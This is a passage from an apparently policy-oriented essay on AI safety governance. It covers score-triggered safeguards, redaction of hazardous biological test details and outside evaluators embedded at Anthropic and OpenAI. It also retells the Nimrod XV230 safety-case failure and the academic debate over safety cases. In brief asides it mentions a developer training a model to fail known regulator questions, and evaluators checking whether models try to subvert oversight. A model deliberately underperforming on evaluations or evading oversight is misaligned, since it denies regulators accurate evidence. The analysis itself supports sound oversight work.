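The delay objection doesn't defeat a safeguard that applies until a reviewer accepts the validity argument, because the safeguard gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence quickly. The safeguard costs $15 million if the alarm is false and the dispute lasts nine months, and more if the reviewer is slow or afraid of blame. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way, except that Anthropic was its own reviewer. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under its 2026 policy the company promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever competitors do, but it has dropped its commitment to pause if it can't put adequate protections in place.

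A fixed deadline limits the cost of a false alarm to $5 million in the example, but the result depends on what happens at the deadline. If the safeguard lapses, a developer can wait for it to end, and the delay objection applies again after three months. If the safeguard continues, the deadline puts little pressure on the reviewer. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, set a regular time for review, but they don't automatically start or stop any safeguard.

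The third rule can adopt the deadline without making the safeguard lapse. The safeguard would start when a score reached the trigger, and the regulator would publish a short reason at the same time. The developer could then submit its validity argument whenever it was ready, and the reviewer would have three months to accept it or name the evidence still missing. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the case would go to a more senior body and the safeguard would stay in place. This suits a $20 million filter that the company can switch off in a day. For an order that takes a model away from all its users, each extra month does so much more harm that the regulator should have to justify every renewal.

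## Whether the documents would reveal hazardous test details

A reviewer can't judge a validity argument without knowing how the developer ran its tests. When the tests concern biological or chemical weapons, those details may be dangerous. Critics worry that if a developer shows in writing that a test closely resembles the real danger, the document will be useful to an attacker.

### What a full file would give away

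The company with the 200 biology questions would probably include some of them in its file, along with the correct answers. The answers are riskier than the questions, because a good answer to a question about a failed experiment is advice on how to fix it. The file would also describe the threat scenario behind the test, including who the attacker is, what they want to make, and which steps the company considers hardest. Even without instructions, a scenario can do harm by drawing attention to a route the reader hadn't considered.

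To justify the link between the test and real laboratory work, the company might also list the steps at which the model fails. An attacker could use that list to decide when to rely on the model and when to consult a human expert. The section on elicitation would describe how the testers got better results from the model than ordinary users do, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights could try the same methods.

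Much of the file would not help an attacker, including the model's score of 116 out of 200, how the graders treated refusals, and what score would have changed the company's conclusion. These details are enough for a reviewer to check the scoring and the sampling error. The hazardous material mostly concerns elicitation and the inference from test results to the real world.

Publishing questions can also spoil a test without helping any attacker, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. Suppose a model would normally answer 40 percent of the 200 questions correctly. Each question it memorises raises its expected score by 0.3 percentage points, so memorising 20 adds 6 points and memorising all 200 raises the score to 100 percent. If the company publishes only one question, it can avoid even the 0.3-point rise by leaving that question out of later scores.

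A leaked test usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the burden falls mostly on the developer, which adds safeguards it doesn't need. A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. If a regulator keeps its own questions and a developer learns what they are, the developer could train the model to fail those specific questions. Testers can replace a leaked test and publish the old one once they stop using it, but a developer may have to withhold dangerous instructions permanently because they remain dangerous.

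### What a developer can safely publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what a public report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. Reed and colleagues later applied this checklist to three company reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. Their examples of information that could be a security risk include details of how to acquire a weapon, how to complete critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

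A developer can leave out such details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that body's statement about what it saw. The body could confirm that the testers followed good elicitation practice without describing their methods.

STREAM also calls for at least one sample question and answer from each test, but allows heavy redaction. Its invented example blanks out the organism, the property in question and about 1,000 words of procedure. A reader can still see that the question requires a long practical plan, has several parts and falls at the 54th percentile of difficulty for the test. These details are enough to tell a test of planning from a test of recall.

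Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no sample questions in any of them. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in such general terms that readers couldn't tell whether it tested memory or reasoning. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have feared revealing dangerous information or spoiling the test, and that they may have withheld details of elicitation because of their commercial value. They recommend publishing a single redacted question, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

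The risk of revealing hazardous details can't explain all the gaps in the reports. For instance, all three left out what result would have overturned the company's conclusion, and an attacker would have had no use for that information. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no confidence intervals. Each of these details appeared in at least one report, so neither was too dangerous to print. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

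These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. STREAM also measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a bad test.

### Separate versions for regulators and the public

Under the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full report on a model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. That report contains random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which may be among the most sensitive material. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The signatory may remove from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

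California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But it doesn't have to routinely send that text to the state, so nobody outside the company might ever compare the two versions. If California adopted a validity requirement on the same terms, a developer could redact hazardous test details, but it could also hide a weak step in its argument.

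### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Anthropic's scaling policy has more detailed rules than SB 53 on who checks the redactions. Its grounds for removing material from a public risk report include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and can object if they think the public one is misleading.

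A report counts as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can make this finding. Anthropic must then get a full outside review, but only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report that omitted most of its evidence about biological weapons would not trigger the review for that reason alone, although the trust could ask for one. This is a significant gap because the safety argument for redaction is strongest for biological tests.

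Anthropic may withhold from an outside reviewer only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses how much Anthropic removed from the public version, whether the stated reasons are sound, and whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. The reviewer also states whether any redacted passage matters to its disagreements with the report. It must keep confidential information secret but is otherwise free to criticise.

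Anthropic had given outsiders this kind of access before it wrote the procedure into its policy. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025), a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that, for another review, the organisation read five passages left out of the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Confidentiality doesn't stop a reviewer from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim on other grounds.

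### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would instead examine the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can partly redact their findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

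OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the assessors examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
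| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight; six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
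| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It reports its complete findings, including those on models it can't discuss publicly, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

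Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers made much the same point to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

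The right to disclose that redactions affected a conclusion is an improvement on some earlier terms. In a note on a previous evaluation, METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions, but it still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

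A developer may also ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that the company can repair. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves advance warning to developers mainly for security vulnerabilities that malicious actors could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. A method for bypassing safeguards might fit this rule, since it becomes much less useful once the company blocks it, but a delay would not help with a hazardous laboratory procedure.

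OpenAI's four agreements focus on misbehaviour, monitoring and the workings of models during training. None focuses on biological or chemical tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how well outside evaluators could handle hazardous test items.

### When readers can't check a threshold claim

Secrecy also excludes readers who might notice a bad argument, as outsiders did with Anthropic's apparent 125 percent threshold and with SWE-Bench Pro. A developer can leave a weak step unexplained if it knows that no outsider can inspect its test.

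The clearest recent case concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company can cross by doubling the rate of AI progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

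Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers couldn't see how close that estimate was to the threshold. Announcing a score of 58 against a threshold of 60 without an uncertainty interval has the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

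METR also made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But additional readers are most useful with evidence of the kind that was hidden. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together.

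Anthropic could argue that speeding up its rivals is a safety risk, since faster development leaves less time for precautions. That may be true, but the same redactions also protect its business, so the company is badly placed to judge the balance alone. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. This shows that commercial secrecy, which the companies openly cite, can block outside checks even where publication would not help anyone build a weapon, but it is not evidence that companies invent safety reasons for hiding poor evidence.

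Redaction doesn't always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. Readers can rely on this statement only as far as they trust METR, but it is much better than an unexplained gap.

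### What remains of the objection

The objection is strong against a rule that developers must publish everything, but much weaker against a rule that they must show everything to a competent reviewer, because attackers and companies collecting training data would then see the documents only if someone leaked them.

Each new reader adds some risk of a leak, but evaluators can take precautions. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved receive information about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. The added risk should also be compared with the existing risk. If 200 employees already have an unredacted risk report, six outside reviewers increase the number of readers by 3 percent. A file with actual test items would have far fewer readers inside the company, so six reviewers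 would increase the number by a larger percentage, and their computers might be less secure. For the most dangerous items, they could read the file on the developer's premises and take no copies.

Some legal barriers would remain even with perfect security. A test may depend on classified information that an American developer can't give to a European regulator. An American agency could review the test and send the regulator a statement of what it checked. The regulator would have to trust that agency, as readers of a STREAM report have to trust whoever vouches for the missing details.

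A validity requirement could make the developer publish the threshold claim, the score and its uncertainty, how much effort it spent on elicitation, and what result would have changed the conclusion. The developer could withhold hazardous items and working methods. It would label each redaction as made for safety, commercial or legal reasons, and the reviewer would state publicly whether the label was accurate and whether the missing material affected the conclusion. If the developer refused to show some evidence even to the reviewer, it could not use that evidence to justify going without a safeguard.

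## Why critics say safety cases became paperwork

Reviewers who have the whole file protect the public only if they read it. Companies in older industries have long written arguments for a regulator or customer to check, mostly as safety cases. In the most notorious example, the official reviewers signed off a file they had not read properly. Critics draw three conclusions from this history, each of which needs its own evidence: that some safety cases were worthless, that the method made them worthless, and that another method would do better.

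*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need one before approval. Offshore oil followed in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, describes the central idea as shifting the burden of proof to the company, which has to convince the regulator that it is managing safety properly. European railway standards and the main standard for car electronics also require safety cases, and some makers of medical devices now need them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, discusses how to adapt safety cases to advanced AI.

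### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British military patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air. According to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from farther back within 90 seconds of refuelling. Less than a minute later, the cabin lost pressure. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

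Fuel had escaped, most likely during refuelling, and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The manufacturers had fitted the original hot-air pipe around 1969, extended the system around 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. All three contributed to the accident, so the danger had existed for decades.

New regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Ministry of Defence had already started on one for the Nimrod, and most of the work went to BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that built it. According to passages from the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the job ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. (Haddon-Cave's later speeches date the outsourcing to 2004-05.)

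Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

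The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody had assessed it properly, and anyone who read the entry could have seen that. This supports the argument that writing things down exposes gaps, but it also shows that doing so achieves little if the people responsible for finding the gaps don't look for them.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have caught the fire risk and saved XV230. He called the actual document "a lamentable job from start to finish". His main explanation was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as a tick-box exercise.

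The 30 years were poor evidence in any case. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone. In November 2004, with the safety case nearly complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

He also blamed the conditions people worked in. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a defence logistics organisation under orders to cut its output costs by 20 percent in about five years, while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan added to its work. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people. Participants at a meeting that September dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader, busy with savings targets, gave the safety case less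 attention than it needed.

Nimrod shows that a safety case can be worthless, but not that the method was to blame, because a distracted organisation might well have mishandled a checklist or an inspection programme too.

### Twelve faults in military safety cases

Haddon-Cave found the same problems in military safety cases generally. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats the review's list of twelve faults. The last column of the table roughly sorts the faults by where they arise.

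| Fault | What Haddon-Cave found | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Repetition and impenetrable detail, often to justify the invoice | Writing |
| Obscure language | Text that readers struggled to understand | Writing |
| Wood for the trees | As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones | Analysis |
| Archaeology | Trawls through decades-old design papers | Analysis |
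| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft | Choice of authors |
| Lack of operator input | Little or no role for crews and maintainers | Choice of authors |
| Disproportionate cost | Spending out of line with the risk | Management |
| Ignoring age | Assessment of the aircraft as designed, not as worn | Analysis |
| Compliance only | A mechanical format that gave the answer the customer wanted | Motive |
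| Weak audits | Checks on the process instead of the substance | Review |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Arguments that the aircraft was safe, not a search for what could make it unsafe | Form of the argument |
| Not a living document | A file that stayed on the shelf | Use |

Only one of the twelve problems, the self-fulfilling prophecy, comes directly from asking someone to argue that a system is safe. "Compliance only" is partly related, since an author who wants approval will tend to find reasons for it. The other ten could occur in almost any large document that a regulator requires. This helps defend safety cases against their rivals, but it is a problem for anyone proposing a new document, because a consultant could pad out a validity argument just as easily.

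Lord Cullen, the judge who had investigated Piper Alpha, heard evidence of similar faults in the rail industry during his inquiry into the 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

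In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work in the 1990s helped establish safety cases as structured arguments, published a list of seven traps in using them. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a flaw because a redesign would cost too much. Another is a lack of people with the skill to challenge an argument rather than write one. A third concerns Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly had helped develop and which draws an argument as a tree of claims and evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and Kelly warned that complicated, colourful ones could make people overconfident.

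He nevertheless recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would play a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, backed by one register of risks. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite, which he abbreviated as SHAPED. He also endorsed advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed.

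By Haddon-Cave's count, the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) reports that the defence secretary told MPs in December 2009 about plans for a military aviation authority, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates its creation to April 2010. However, UK Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the term "safety case" rather than the review's new name, and calls the concept best practice. Safety cases also remained expensive at first. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million, over seven times the cost of the first.

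### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. She uses the Nimrod aircraft as her example in testimony on offshore drilling, which the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

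Leveson's wider argument against safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is mainly about confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, describes this bias in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) as a loop in which people act on a belief, interpret their experience as confirming it, and then believe it more strongly. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence of safety. Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads the result may start to think the same way instead of challenging it.

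Some invented numbers show how much damage this could do. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous. Skilled authors can write a convincing safety case for 90 percent of the safe systems and, because they see what they hope to see, for 80 percent of the dangerous ones. A regulator who receives a convincing case should lower the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to only about 9, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.81) is 9 percent. If a critical reviewer catches three-quarters of the convincing but wrong cases and rejects none of the sound ones, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. On these figures, a safety case without a critical reviewer is close to useless as evidence, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

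The size of the bias in practice is unclear. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, argues that earlier researchers have shown an untainted safety case to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Hobbs then reports an experiment on whether the notation used to write a safety argument affects its structure. The experiment doesn't test whether reviewers miss more flaws when they read an argument for safety than when they read the same evidence without one, which is the comparison most needed to support Leveson's objection.

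Other engineers doubt that the problem is special to safety cases. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes* (2014), Ladkin asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft parts in the United States don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Those specialists work largely from detailed rules, in an industry that Leveson holds up as a model. Another engineer in the discussion agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. This engineer had worked on a rail project with 50 people over three years and found the safety case a good way to keep track of hazards as staff came and went. By the end, the team had evidence of corrective action for every hazard, whereas the Nimrod file still had 40 percent of its hazards open at handover. This is one satisfied engineer's account, though, and is weak evidence of how often safety cases work this well.

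### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, wrote a detailed reply to Leveson in December 2011 and revised it in 2014. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, published it. Wilkinson concentrates on one sentence in Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, where she claims that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". He points out that she gives no source and says that published North Sea data don't support the claim.

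Wilkinson accepts much of the rest of Leveson's critique, including her point that nobody has rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Wilkinson also finds most of her recommendations sensible, but says mature systems such as Britain's had already adopted most of them. Leveson objects that it is difficult to prove something is safe, and Wilkinson answers that detailed rules have the same problem, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson's remedy for confirmation bias is a regulator with the skill and status to challenge the safety case. Wilkinson thinks Leveson neglects this remedy and relies too heavily on Nimrod, a badly flawed version of the method.

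Wilkinson and Leveson both have a stake in the argument. Wilkinson spent ten years regulating North Sea platforms, including work on the safety case rules, was the main architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator, and was under contract to the Chemical Safety Board at the time. Leveson co-owns a safety engineering company and has developed a rival approach that treats accidents as failures of control.

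Wilkinson is right on the narrow point about the accident rate, since a claim without a source can't carry much weight. But the reply to the bias objection depends on having a good regulator, which the Nimrod team lacked. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists among the standard criticisms that a safety case's value depends on the culture of the people regulating it. A contributor to the same *NYTimes* thread makes a similar criticism, that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review instead of replacing it. Leveson's supporters and Wilkinson's mostly agree on this point.

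### The offshore record

The North Sea ought to be the best test, because the rules changed at a known time after a known disaster. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, a paper for air accident investigators, claims that major accidents kept recurring there until the safety case rules came in and have since ceased. Zotov also describes a fixed rule on firefighting water that looked sensible but was counterproductive, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better.

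Even if Zotov is right about the accidents, the inference from them is weak. Suppose that before the new rules, a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened on average once every 15 years. If nothing had improved, the chance of going 28 years without another would be about 15 percent (e^(−28/15)). A clean record of that length is only mild evidence of improvement, and it doesn't identify the cause, since companies and regulators changed many other things after 1988.

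Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson notes that they don't track the risk of a major explosion. The official figures Wilkinson cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after.

The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. In 2003 the Vectra Group, a consultancy, reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British rules, and Wilkinson quotes its conclusions. The review found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on whether safety cases improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and in one or two instances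 there were suggestions that the expense could make it uneconomic to keep operating.

Those offshore complaints are chiefly about money, and the best-documented accounts of box-ticking come from aircraft and railways. But the offshore rules would allow the same decline. British law requires each company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and lets it decide how to show that it has done so. A company that knows roughly what an acceptable document looks like can copy the last one. In 2013, 25 years after Piper Alpha, Haddon-Cave warned an offshore conference about the "false comfort" of compliance, which draws attention to the process and away from the problem.

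The early research paper *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of detailed evidence for a large system can obscure the main argument. A regulator with 2,000 pages and a month to read them will probably read only a sample, and an author who knows this has less reason to fix the pages the regulator is likely to skip.

### What researchers know about whether safety cases work

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases comes from, so they have no obvious motive to disparage the method. After reviewing studies, they write that the evidence for its value is "poor" and that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy.

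Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice across several industries in 2016 to see whether healthcare providers should adopt safety cases. They pointed out that little had been done to evaluate the method. In a 2017 report for NASA, the US space agency, David Rinehart, John Knight and J. Rowanhill collected seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. But their evidence came from interviews and existing literature, which included very little systematic research. People who write safety cases for a living tend to speak well of them, and their views can show that they find the method useful, but not that it prevents accidents.

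Mallory Graydon, a NASA researcher, tried in 2020 to turn such claims into hypotheses that researchers could test. Each hypothesis is that a particular form of argument gives some person more or better value of some kind than an alternative does. For example, one could be that a written argument helps regulators find more design flaws than a list of hazards does. Habli and colleagues think this is progress but object that the hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of argument.

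They also think it is pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, because safety cases certainly have some effect, if only by using up money that could have gone to other safety work. It is more useful to compare a safety case with whatever else the same money would buy. For the Nimrod, £400,000 might have paid for engineers to inspect the aircraft with its maintainers, looking for places where fuel could reach hot metal. Nobody knows whether the engineers would have found the fault, but it is hard to believe they would have done worse than the safety case did.

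Habli and colleagues sketch a study of this kind for aircraft software. It would compare a safety case containing a structured argument, a detailed hazard log, and the records that the usual aviation software standard requires. Researchers would interview and observe the engineers to see whether they understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues expect a clearer argument to make little difference for a conventional braking system, because engineers already know how those fail. For software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the taxiway, they find it plausible that a rigorous argument would reduce incidents. They add that too much formality could make things worse by confusing the people who use the argument.

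They base this on the McDermid Square, which holds that the less familiar the problem and the solution, the more argument and independent scrutiny a system needs. On that reasoning, a written argument should be most useful for something like a new AI model and least useful for a mature product. But this prediction is untested, and the study that would test it has only been sketched. Habli and colleagues say that such a study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it. Senior managers are unlikely to approve duplicating the safety work on a real project so that researchers can compare two methods.

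The evidence doesn't establish that the safety case method causes worthless documents. The same faults turned up in military aviation and on the railways, and confirmation bias is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has a comparison group. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe also came from 30 years of flying and predated its safety case. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that requiring a safety case doesn't by itself make people look for danger. In a complacent organisation, the requirement may do some harm, because a completed file gives people a reason to stop worrying.

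### Whether another method would do better

Leveson prefers the example of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for ensuring that its submarines stay watertight and can resurface. She says that the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average before 1963, when it created SUBSAFE after the *Thresher* sank, and that it lost none in the following 48 years. In fact, the *Scorpion* sank in 1968, though the Navy had not yet certified it under the programme. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 19 more submarines by 2011. A fall from 19 to one is far too large to be luck, which makes this record much stronger than the offshore one.

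The Navy became much safer, but it adopted a stricter programme while it was also learning more about building and operating submarines, so the improvement may not be due to the programme alone. Wilkinson also doubts that the Navy's experience applies to offshore platforms. The Navy runs a few classes of similar vessels under one command, so it can write detailed rules for all of them. Offshore companies operate many kinds of platform, often one of each, and Wilkinson argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology.

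Commercial aviation is another of Leveson's success stories, and it too relies heavily on detailed standards. Some researchers want software regulators to do the same, replacing safety cases with highly prescriptive standards for each field. This approach is likely to appeal to readers of the Nimrod review because an inspector can check whether a company ran a specified test, even if its managers are complacent. A contributor to the same *NYTimes* thread lists a related worry, that setting goals without rules may lead engineers to put their effort into calculating risk instead of improving the design.

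The advantage of fixed rules depends on knowing what to put in them. Aviation could draw on decades of crashes and investigations. Developers of advanced AI have no such record, and Anthropic has given up specifying in advance which tests will settle whether a model is dangerous. A rule could still require a few things that everyone agrees on, such as a confidence interval and a test that gives the model tools and repeated attempts, and leave the developer to argue the rest. Lord Cullen recommended a similar mixture after Piper Alpha, and Britain and Australia adopted one for their offshore industries. No study has compared the mixture with rules alone or safety cases alone, so the choice still depends on judgment about the technology and the likely quality of the regulator.

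## Whether AI developers' written arguments test claims or defend them

Confirmation bias is a particular worry in AI because a developer usually writes the argument about its own model and also judges whether it succeeds. Supporters of requiring written arguments expect authors to discover weak points as they write, while critics expect them to defend a conclusion their employer already wants. One insider has described both effects at the same company.

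### What the writing did inside Anthropic

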